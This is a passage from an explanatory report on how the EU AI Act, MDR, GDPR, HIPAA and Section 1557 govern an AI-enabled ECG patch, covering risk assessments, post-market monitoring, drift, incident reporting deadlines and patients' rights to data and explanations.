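The hospital must send the results to the market surveillance authority using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps supervise the Act. The office was still developing the template in mid-2026, according to *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a guide from the software vendor Aona AI. In the meantime, hospitals can consult *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), which proposes key elements for a model template. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in the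 EU's database of high-risk systems.

The duty is less certain if the triage software is itself a medical device. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines allow for this possibility. If the product-law route alone governs such software, as the MDCG holds, a hospital could argue that Article 27 no longer applies. The article's wording supports the opposite view, because the software remains on the list that Article 6(2) refers to. A hospital that does the assessment anyway avoids the dispute with little extra work, since it needs most of the information for its data protection assessment.

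### The HIPAA risk analysis

The Security Rule requires the Ohio hospital and its business associates to make an "accurate and thorough" assessment of risks to electronic protected health information. They must then reduce those risks to a reasonable and appropriate level. The maker assesses its servers, and the hospital assesses its systems.

Following the usual steps in HHS guidance, the maker would list every place where it stores or sends Ohio recordings, identify threats and weak points at each one, and estimate how likely an incident is and how much damage it would do. It would then rank the risks and record its decisions. The rule sets no interval for repeating the analysis, but both organisations have to review their security when their systems or surroundings change, which would include adding a language model that writes reports.

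The analysis concerns information security, but it can also bear on patient safety. If ransomware stopped the maker's servers for three days, the hospital would receive no reports, which is a loss of availability. If an attacker replaced one patient's trace with another's, the data would lose integrity. The analysis does not cover a missed arrhythmia in an intact recording.

In January 2025 the Office for Civil Rights proposed stricter requirements. Bourque (2026), in *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*, attributes the proposal to the rise in large data breaches between 2018 and 2023. Hospitals and their business associates would have to:

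- keep an inventory of technology and a map of how patient data move through it, and update both at least once a year
- review a written risk analysis at least once a year
- encrypt patient data and use multi-factor authentication, with limited exceptions
- scan for weaknesses every six months and run a simulated attack every year

The office wrote in the preamble that HIPAA protects patient data in AI training sets, prediction models and algorithm data that a hospital or business associate maintains for its regulated work. It expected organisations to include AI software that handles such data in their inventories. Their risk analyses should consider how much patient data the software can access and who receives its output. The Ohio hospital would list the patch's software and record that the maker receives full traces.

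The proposal is not law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that these dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule continues to apply. Hospitals can already use the proposal's AI questions, because an analysis that omits a major recipient of patient data is unlikely to be thorough under the existing rule either.

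### The American duty to reduce discrimination

US law addresses biased tools separately, in Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance reform. Section 1557 bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funds. Its implementing rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, the term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. In the preamble, HHS confirms that the term includes AI and gives the example of an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of a severe cardiac event.

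The Ohio hospital has had two further duties since 1 May 2025. It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure one of the protected characteristics, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The maker has neither duty unless it receives federal health funds itself. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) explains that HHS declined to make developers share the hospital's liability. What counts as reasonable depends on, among other things:

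- the hospital's size and resources
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended, or customised it
- whether the developer warned it about possible discrimination
- whether it has a process for evaluating tools

The emphasis on inputs leaves a gap. If the patch's software used age and sex together with the trace, the hospital would have to identify the software and try to reduce the risk of discrimination. If the software analyses only the trace, the hospital may have neither duty, even if the software misses more cases in one ethnic group. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but it does not expressly require the hospital to look for the problem. The rule does not cover scheduling and staffing tools, and the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that many other tools used in health care are also outside it.

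Section 92.210 remains in force. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but the list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include it. The American College of Radiology observed in 2025 that changed priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's enforcement intentions less clear.

In July 2026, HHS also ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI, the federal ban on racial discrimination in funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a group without anyone intending it, as most biased software does. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* stresses that the change applies only to Title VI. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the Ohio hospital could argue that an unintended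 racial gap no longer breaches the general ban in 92.210. The hospital would still have duties to identify tools and reduce risk, because it can fail to make reasonable efforts without intending to discriminate.

### A risk register for the ECG patch

A risk register is a table of an organisation's risks and its response to each. The register below also lists the assessments that would identify each risk.

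| Risk | Size and possible harm | Main measures | Caught by | Not caught by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case | 100 per 50,000 patients; stroke | Adjust the trigger; warn that a clear result does not rule out atrial fibrillation | Maker's risk management; possibly the Munich hospital's data protection assessment | HIPAA analysis, unless lost or altered data caused the miss |
| Subgroup error | Sensitivity in a minority group could be as low as 77%; more strokes in that group | Test more cases; publish results by group | Maker's risk management, if it analyses groups separately; data protection assessments, if they consider discrimination | HIPAA analysis; probably the identification duty in 92.210 |
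| Data leak | Two weeks of heart data with each patient's identity; loss of privacy | Encrypt; store identities separately; delete early | Data protection assessments; HIPAA analysis; Article 9 of the AI Act from 2028 | ISO 14971, unless the leak leads to injury or damage |

The subgroup error is the easiest of these to overlook. In the earlier test, 40 of the 1,000 people with atrial fibrillation belonged to the minority. If the software found only 77% of the minority's cases, it would miss about nine of the 40 instead of four. Overall sensitivity would fall only from 90% to 89.5%, and a maker that recorded only the average would see no reason to act. ISO 14971 does not require a separate estimate for each ethnic group, but Article 9 of the AI Act will make it harder to defend leaving these estimates out, since discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights.

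None of the four assessments has to include cases missed because nobody read a correct alarm in time. Suppose the software raises an alarm on Friday evening, nobody at the hospital reads it until Monday, and the patient has a stroke on Sunday. The maker can design a louder alarm and state how quickly someone should respond, but Article 9(3) of the AI Act doesn't extend to the hospital's staffing. The data protection assessment covers the use of data, and Article 27 does not apply to the patch. The HIPAA risk analysis doesn't cover the delay either, because the recording was secure and available throughout. A careful hospital would address the delay in its general patient safety work. Article 26 of the AI Act will require the hospital to assign competent people to oversee the system, but not to assess what happens when they are off duty.

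If an American company that is not subject to the GDPR holds the de-identified Ohio archive, neither HIPAA nor the GDPR requires it to analyse the risk of a leak.

### Whether the assessments duplicate each other

The device industry also complains that these assessments duplicate work. RAPS's *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026) instead presents the AI Act as a complement to the MDR's foundation in patient safety. One way to test the complaint is to ask, for each assessment, what no one would be required to examine without it.

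Without the data protection assessment, no one would have to justify storing five years of traces. Without the HIPAA analysis, no one would examine the Ohio hospital's own network, because the German maker's assessments do not cover it. The ISO 14971 process is currently the only structured comparison of missed cases with false alarms. If that process stayed and Article 9 of the AI Act were removed, the analysis of health risks would lose very little, and the main loss would be the design-stage review of discrimination and privacy. The complaint is therefore largely right about the part of Article 9 that covers health risks, but weak elsewhere.

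EU legislators addressed much of this overlap by letting organisations combine documents. Article 9(10) of the AI Act lets the maker add the Act's risk management to its existing device procedures. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* recommends this instead of "building a parallel compliance silo". If the Commission also uses its power to limit overlapping duties, it will find it easier to show that device law matches the AI Act's protection against strokes than its protection against discrimination.

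The AI Omnibus gave hospitals a similar option. The original Article 27(4) stated that the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlap. The amended version lets a hospital refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them. Under Article 27(2), the hospital may also rely on its earlier assessments in similar cases, or on one by the provider. For the triage software, the Munich hospital could reuse its description of the data and the security measures. It would probably still need new passages on how often it uses the system, how nurses oversee it and where patients can complain, because Article 35 of the GDPR does not specifically require these.

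The maker can use the same list of servers, access rights and threats for the HIPAA analysis and the European assessments, although no provision links them. It then has to draw separate conclusions, because encryption that is reasonable under HIPAA may not justify keeping the recordings under the GDPR.

Separate files can also hide a conflict, because each can look complete by itself. A privacy team may decide that the maker should not collect patients' ethnic origin, while the engineers' risk file lists that information as necessary to check for subgroup errors. The maker would do better to have both teams work from one register and to record who decided between the two aims, and why.

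## Monitoring the product in use and reporting failures

The MDR requires the maker of the ECG patch to keep collecting evidence while the product is in use, because a risk assessment made before the first sale cannot show how the patch will perform three years later, after several software updates and a change of electrode supplier. From August 2028, the AI Act will add to the maker's duties and require the Munich hospital to monitor the software too. The Act's articles on monitoring and incident reports have formally applied since August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, and no medical device counts as high-risk yet.

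### What the hospital and the maker each have to do

Most of the hospital's duties under Article 26 of the AI Act (text reproduced by Osborne Clarke) depend on something the maker must provide.

| Task | Munich hospital (Article 26) | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Take measures to ensure that staff follow them | Supply clear and complete instructions (Article 13) |
| Human oversight | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14) |
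| Input data | Ensure that data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative | Specify the input data when appropriate (Article 13) |
| Logs | Keep those under its control for at least six months | Build in automatic logging (Article 12); keep logs under its control for at least six months (Article 19) |
| Monitoring | Monitor operation and inform the maker where relevant | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime (Article 72) |
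| Suspected danger | Suspend use; inform the maker or distributor and the authority without undue delay | Investigate the cause and inform the authority; correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act (Article 20) |

The hospital monitors the patch "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the maker largely decides how much monitoring the hospital must do. If the maker told the hospital to compare 200 reports a year with a cardiologist's own reading, the hospital could catch missed arrhythmias. It would catch far fewer if it only had to report malfunctions, because a report that misses an arrhythmia looks exactly like a correct all-clear.

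The hospital controls the patch's input data to the extent that its nurses choose where to place the electrodes and which patients wear it. A ward that used a patch designed for adults on children would probably breach this duty as well as the duty to follow the instructions.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems. A useful entry for the patch would record the time, software version, signal quality, confidence score, label and any correction by a cardiologist. Most of these logs are on the maker's servers, so the maker has to keep them. The Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. The hospital can argue for longer, because a patient with a missed arrhythmia may have a stroke two years later, and if the logs are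 gone, nobody can establish which software version read the recording. If the logs identify patients, the GDPR also requires a reason for keeping them.

The MDR already requires the maker to have a surveillance plan and use the findings to update its risk file and clinical evaluation. For a class IIb device, the maker must also write a safety report at least once a year and make it available to the notified body. Makers may build the AI Act's monitoring into this system if doing so protects people equally well. MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) identifies interactions with other AI systems as the major addition. Makers will have to look for such interactions where relevant, for example when a hospital feeds one vendor's risk score into another vendor's alarm.

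The European Commission still has to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which are due by 2 September 2027. They replace the binding template that the original Act required by February 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also announces separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers.

### Whether clinicians notice the software's mistakes

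Under Article 14, the maker must enable the people who oversee the patch to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. For example, the maker could show the relevant part of the trace beside each label and ask the cardiologist to confirm or reject the label.

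Experiments show how strong automation bias can be. *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai et al., 2003) tested 30 junior doctors on interpreting ECGs with and without a computer's reading. When the computer was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong interpretation 68% of the time if they saw its reading and 35% if they did not. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

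Explaining a model's predictions may not solve the problem. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced it by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between the two reductions could have been due to chance.

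These studies used test cases, so participants may have been less careful than they would be with patients. But they also encountered errors far more often than users of a good product would, and people tend to be less watchful when errors are rare.

Long-term use of AI may also weaken the skills needed to oversee it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the decline.

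For the patch, the choice of recordings to review matters more than the screen design. A cardiologist who checks only alarms can reject the false ones but never sees the 100 missed cases among the 46,650 recordings without an alarm. To find those cases, the hospital has to give its overseers time to read some of the recordings without an alarm too, preferably before seeing the software's label.

### Detecting drift

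Drift is a fall in performance caused by changes in patients, equipment or medical practice while the software stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had caused it to raise spurious alerts.

Staff notice that kind of drift because it creates extra work. Drift that makes the patch miss more cases is much harder to notice. At the accuracy stated in the brochure, the software raises an alarm for 3,350 of 50,000 patients, or 6.7%. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the software would miss 200 cases instead of 100, but the alarm rate would only fall to 6.5%. The maker can treat changes in patients' ages or in the noise on the traces as signs that accuracy might be falling, but cannot tell from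 them whether it is.

Measuring the fall requires many correct diagnoses for comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, cardiologists would need about 86 confirmed cases, which at a prevalence of 2% means reading about 4,300 unselected recordings. Few hospitals could do this alone. The maker can combine results from all its customers. It also has the confidence scores, which the hospital cannot demand under the Data Act, so it can select recordings that scored just below the alarm trigger. Its surveillance duties under the MDR also give it a firmer basis under the GDPR for this work than for training a new product.

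The hospital must report problems it notices and suspend use if patients may be in danger, while the maker must find the cause and correct the software. If the hospital caused the problem, for instance by buying cheaper electrodes that the instructions rule out, it must change its own practice.

### How many hospitals test their models

The best figures come from the United States, where 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their health record systems in 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports how many of these hospitals evaluated their models.

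| Type of evaluation | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

An earlier study found lower rates of testing. It used 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of those using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. These results are close to the 63% and 44% that Chang and colleagues give for "all or most models" in 2023. Comparing the earlier 44% with the later 74% would therefore greatly exaggerate the improvement. On the stricter "all or most models" measure, testing for bias rose from 44% to 57% in one year.

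The 2024 figures may still be too favourable, because only 51% of hospitals responded, those hospitals described their own practice, and the survey did not measure how thorough their tests were. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models that predict inpatient risks than models for billing or outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins tested more often, so patients at poorer hospitals may have less protection from the same software.

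### When an update needs a new assessment

Makers often respond to drift by retraining the software. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment if the retraining is a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose. The MDCG stresses that the term has its own meaning in the AI Act, so substantial modifications may not be the same changes that need a notified body's approval under the MDR. OpenRegulatory's *MDR/IVDR and the AI Act interplay* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, recommends testing each update under both laws separately.

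A maker can avoid repeated assessments by having the notified body check its planned changes during the first one. The MDCG adds that updates within such a plan should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. The AI Act should exempt the patch's planned changes, even though its software stays fixed between yearly updates. Article 43(4) expressly exempts such changes only for systems that continue to learn after sale, but the general definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes for every system.

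The FDA calls such a document a predetermined change control plan. In 2022, Congress gave the agency the power to approve these plans. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product, and the maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new submission. The MDCG expects international guidance on these plans to serve as a basis for future EU guidance.

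| Update to the patch | AI Act, from August 2028 | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining under an approved plan; the new version passes every test | Not substantial | No new submission |
| The same retraining, but sensitivity for women falls below the agreed limit | Outside the plan; probably substantial if released | Maker may not release it under the plan |
| A new type of model that the plan does not mention | Substantial if it affects compliance | Probably a new submission |
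| Extension from adults to children | Substantial, because the purpose changes | New submission |
| Corrected spelling in the report | Not substantial | No new submission |

Advance plans suit AI well, because a maker that faces months of review for every update may leave an outdated model in use. However, an update only has to pass the tests in the plan. If the maker checks every version against recordings from 2027, the tests will not show how the software performs on the patients and electrodes of 2031. The notified body and the FDA should therefore expect the plan to include new test recordings at regular intervals.

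Even a maker that never updates its software will have to comply with the AI Act before long, because the MDCG treats each individual product, rather than each model, as placed on the market separately. A unit first sold in September 2028 must meet the Act's requirements even if it is identical to one sold in July.

### Deadlines for reporting failures

The laws define reportable failures differently, and the periods run from the moment when the responsible party becomes aware of the failure.

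| Rule | What triggers a report | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: most high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Provider to the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure |
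| AI Act, Article 73(10): medical devices | Only a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Provider to the authority that the member state has chosen | 15 days; 2 for a widespread infringement |
| MDR, Article 87 | An incident that caused, or could have caused, death, serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat | Manufacturer to the device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a public health threat |
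| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Processor to controller; controller to the data protection authority and, if the risk is high, to patients | 72 hours for the authority; no undue delay for the others |
| HIPAA Breach Notification Rule | A breach of unsecured protected health information | Business associate to hospital; hospital to patients and HHS, and to the media if it affects more than 500 residents of a state | No unreasonable delay, at most 60 days; yearly reports to HHS for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people |
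| FDA device reporting | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Maker to the FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |

Article 73(10) of the AI Act spares the maker from reporting the same injury under two laws. The MDR is also stricter than the AI Act on near misses, because it covers incidents that might have led to serious harm. However, the AI Act's exception does not expressly cover hospitals. Under Article 26(5), the Munich hospital must immediately tell the maker about any serious incident, including an injury, and then inform the authorities. German device law already requires hospitals to report suspected serious incidents to the federal device authority without delay.

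The European Commission has published draft guidance on Article 73 with a reporting template. In the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours for deployers, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the Commission planned for the final guidance to apply from August 2026, before the AI Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties.

The Digital Omnibus proposal, which is not law, would give controllers 96 hours to report a data breach to the authority and would require reports only for breaches likely to create a high risk.

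### One faulty update, six deadlines

Suppose that on 1 September 2028 the maker installs an update with two mistakes. A new noise filter removes some irregular heartbeats, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. A wrong server setting lets anyone with the right link download traces with patients' names. Over the next ten days, the software analyzes recordings from 1,200 patients in Munich and 800 in Ohio. About 24 of the Munich patients have atrial fibrillation, and the software misses about ten of them instead of about two.

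On 11 September, a cardiologist in Munich examines a patient who has had a stroke and finds atrial fibrillation in a recording that the software had cleared. The hospital suspends use of the patch and tells the maker the same day. On 12 September, the maker discovers that a stranger has downloaded all 2,000 patients' traces, and it informs both hospitals.

| Latest date | Report |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Munich hospital informs the maker of the stroke, under the draft guidance's 24-hour limit |
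| 15 September | Munich hospital reports the leak to its data protection authority |
| 21 or 26 September | Maker reports the stroke to the German device authority; the earlier date applies if the deterioration was unanticipated |
| 27 September | Maker reports the leak under the AI Act, if it counts as a serious incident |
| 11 October | Maker reports to the FDA, or earlier if urgent action is necessary |
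| 11 November | Ohio hospital notifies patients, HHS and probably the media |

The duty to report under the AI Act is the least certain. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but the maker could argue that a server setting, rather than the AI system, caused the leak. The Ohio notification date also depends on how promptly the maker warns the hospital. A business associate may have up to 60 days to inform the hospital, which then normally has another 60, so patients could wait about four months.

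The manufacturer should restore the previous version at once but keep a copy of the faulty one and its logs. The MDR forbids manufacturers from altering a device during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless they inform the authority first.

The hospitals must notify all 2,000 people whose traces leaked, but none of the deadlines in the table requires anyone to contact the ten Munich patients whose cases were missed. The maker sends the hospitals a safety notice about the missed cases. The Munich patients' hospital then has to find them by rereading the recordings, and national medical law determines what it must tell them. The reports also go to separate authorities, so the device authority may not learn that the same update caused a leak, even though the leak would be a good reason to inspect how the maker tests its updates.

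### Losses of accuracy that nobody reports

The faulty update was discovered because a doctor connected a stroke with an all-clear. If sensitivity instead fell by two percentage points a year for five years, the software would eventually miss twice as many cases, possibly without anyone making that connection. The GDPR and HIPAA would not require a report, because nobody had lost or exposed any data. Article 73 of the AI Act would not apply either, unless the decline also breached duties that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination.

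The MDR could in principle require a manufacturer that knew about the decline to report it, because it counts a deterioration in performance as an incident, and as a serious one if it might lead to serious harm. It also requires manufacturers to report a significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could affect the balance of benefits and risks. But these rules depend on someone discovering the missed cases. Article 72 of the AI Act should help, because it requires manufacturers to collect performance data actively, though it does not specify how often they must compare the software's results with a doctor's diagnosis.

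American law leaves a wider gap because the FDA does not generally require makers to measure a device's accuracy after clearance. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comments on how to evaluate the performance of AI devices in practice. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's adverse event data for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

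Recalls reveal only some product failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and about 43% of all recalls took place within a year of authorisation. Early recalls probably reflect faults present at launch, whereas drift takes time to develop. The 890 devices with no recall may not have remained accurate, since a company recalls a product only after someone has found a problem.

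Until the AI Act's duties begin, the Munich hospital can use its purchase contract to ask for the missing information. The maker would have to report the patch's sensitivity each year, by software version and patient group, with the number of confirmed cases behind each figure.

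## Giving patients information, explanations and compensation

Because of the faulty update of September 2028, about ten Munich patients received reports that wrongly ruled out atrial fibrillation. One of them, a 68-year-old woman, has had a stroke. She wants to know what the software did with her recording, why it found nothing and who will pay for her care. A 70-year-old man in Ohio, whose stroke followed the same mistake, has the same questions but must rely on different laws.

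### What the hospital has to tell the patient

When the Munich hospital fitted the patch, Article 13 of the GDPR required it to give the woman the following information: who controls her data, why and on what legal ground the hospital processes them, who receives them, how long the hospital keeps them and which rights she has. She should therefore know that the maker received her recording. The notice doesn't have to mention AI as such. The GDPR requires information about an automated system's logic only when the system makes decisions covered by Article 22.

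People whose archived ECGs trained the software are less likely to hear about it. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, the maker must inform them within a month of obtaining their data, but it can publish a general notice instead if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. The maker has 50,000 archived recordings and no names, so it would probably rely on this exception, and few former patients will look at its website.

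German medical law covers the missed diagnosis itself. Under section 630c of the Civil Code, a doctor who can see signs of a treatment error must tell the patient about them if the patient asks, or if doing so is necessary to avert a danger to health. The other nine or so patients still have untreated atrial fibrillation, so the hospital has to contact them without waiting for questions. It might argue that a fault in the maker's software is not its own treatment error, but it would still have to pass on the corrected diagnosis because the patients need treatment.

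### Obtaining the recording and the score

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the woman to a copy of her data, normally within one month, and she doesn't have to give a reason. In FT v DW (C-307/22), a German patient wanted his dental records to prepare a claim against his dentist, who asked him to pay for the copy. The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that the first copy is free even if the patient wants it for a lawsuit, and that it must include full documents if the patient needs them to understand the data.

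The patient should ask for the trace, the label, the software version and the confidence score. The score is probably personal data because it is an assessment of her heart, so the hospital would have to obtain it from the maker, which is the hospital's processor. She may therefore get a score that the hospital cannot demand for itself under the Data Act.

The Digital Omnibus proposal, which is not law, could weaken this route. As drafted in November 2025, it would let controllers refuse or charge for access requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A hospital facing a claim could try to argue that a request like the woman's is such an abuse.

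Her other rights depend on which copy of the recording she has in mind.

| Right | Hospital's medical file | Maker's training copy |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | Yes | Yes, if the maker can identify her recording |
| Correction (Article 16) | Yes, for the entry "no atrial fibrillation" | Yes, for the same wrong label |
| Objection (Article 21) | Only if the hospital relies on a public task or legitimate interests | Yes, if the maker relies on legitimate interests |
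| Erasure (Article 17) | Not while German law requires the hospital to keep the file, normally ten years after treatment | Yes, after a successful objection or withdrawn consent, unless erasure would seriously impair research |

If the patient asks for erasure, she could lose the recording, which is her best evidence. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, she can instead require the maker to keep data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a legal claim.

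### Removing one patient from a trained model

A patient may object after the maker has retrained its software on her recording. The maker can easily delete the stored copy, but the recording has also influenced the model's parameters. The right to erasure does not extend to the model if it is anonymous by the EDPB's test, but if personal data remain in it, the maker has to find a way to remove them.

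The most reliable method is to retrain the model from the beginning without her recording. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a version that needs less computation. The developer divides the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one patient, the developer retrains only the model that used that patient's part, which is a twentieth of the work. But each model learns from fewer cases, which can reduce accuracy, especially for rare conditions. Other methods adjust the finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on the recording, but it is difficult to prove that no trace remains.

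For a medical device, the retrained model is also an update that needs testing and perhaps a new assessment. The maker would probably collect erasure requests and remove the recordings at the next yearly update, although Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay. If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order the developer to delete the whole model, according to the EDPB's opinion. Deleting the model behind a device in use could leave other patients without monitoring, so the authority would have to weigh their interests too.

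### Whether the software made a decision about the patient

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice interpreted this right broadly in SCHUFA (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer would have no remedy, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not be required to.

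The Munich patients are in a comparable position if cardiologists read only the recordings that trigger an alarm. A doctor then makes the diagnosis for those recordings, but nobody looks at the other 46,650 of every 50,000, and the software's all-clear may determine whether the patient gets further tests. A missed chance of treatment is comparable in significance to a refused loan. The hospital could answer that a doctor still considers the patient's symptoms, or that a test result is only information for a later decision. Both arguments are reasonable, and SCHUFA concerned a contract, so it is uncertain whether Article 22 applies.

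If Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the software's all-clears, the hospital needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the software uses health data. The hospital must also let the patient have a person review the result. Asking a doctor to approve each all-clear would avoid Article 22 only if the doctor had the time and authority to disagree.

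A decision under Article 22 also entitles the patient to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

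For the woman in Munich, an adequate answer might be: "The software gave your recording a score of 0.46, below the 0.50 at which it raises an alarm. A new filter had removed some of your irregular heartbeats as noise. With those beats included, the score would have been 0.81." This explanation would help her far more than the model's source code, and it would reveal few of the maker's secrets. If the maker still claimed secrecy, the ruling would require it to send the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the maker's interest in secrecy.

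### Where the AI Act's rights stop

The AI Act contains two rights that would suit the woman better, because they also cover decisions that a person makes with a computer's help. Article 26(11), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision based on its output. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

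Both provisions cover only systems listed in Annex III, which include triage software. From December 2027, a patient whom such software placed at the back of the queue can ask the hospital why. The provisions do not give the woman with the stroke this right, because the patch is classified as high-risk only under product law.

The Act's recitals do not explain the restriction. Recital 171 refers only to "certain high-risk AI systems". One possible justification is that most Annex I products, such as lifts and toys, make no decisions about individuals, but legislators could have included medical devices separately. A better justification is that national medical law already requires doctors to explain a diagnosis. However, a doctor who has only the label can tell the woman that the software found nothing but not why. Article 13 already requires the maker to give hospitals information for interpreting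 the output, so the hospital could pass some of it on with little effort.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, a March 2026 statement by three legal scholars, argues that device law alone does not protect patients well enough. The scholars opposed a proposal, which legislators later dropped, to remove devices from most of the AI Act. They argued that many risks arise when clinicians use a system, while the MDR and IVDR focus on manufacturers and impose no comparable duties on hospitals. The same argument applies to explanations, because only the hospital can say what part the software played in a particular patient's care. It is hard to defend a right to explanation that protects people against decisions harmful to their health but excludes nearly all medical devices.

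The woman has one right under the AI Act. Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to the market surveillance authority. If her patch was sold after the device duties began in August 2028, she could complain that the maker had not tested the update properly. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision and can order the maker to correct or withdraw the product. Under Article 82, it can also require measures against a system that complies with the Act but endangers health. Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision in her own case, and the authority cannot award her money.

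### Complaints and damages under the GDPR

The data protection authority has firmer duties towards people who complain. It must investigate their complaints to an appropriate extent, and they can go to court if it does not report on progress or the outcome within three months. In two further cases involving SCHUFA (C-26/22 and C-64/22), the Court of Justice held that courts must be able to review the authority's decision on a complaint in full.

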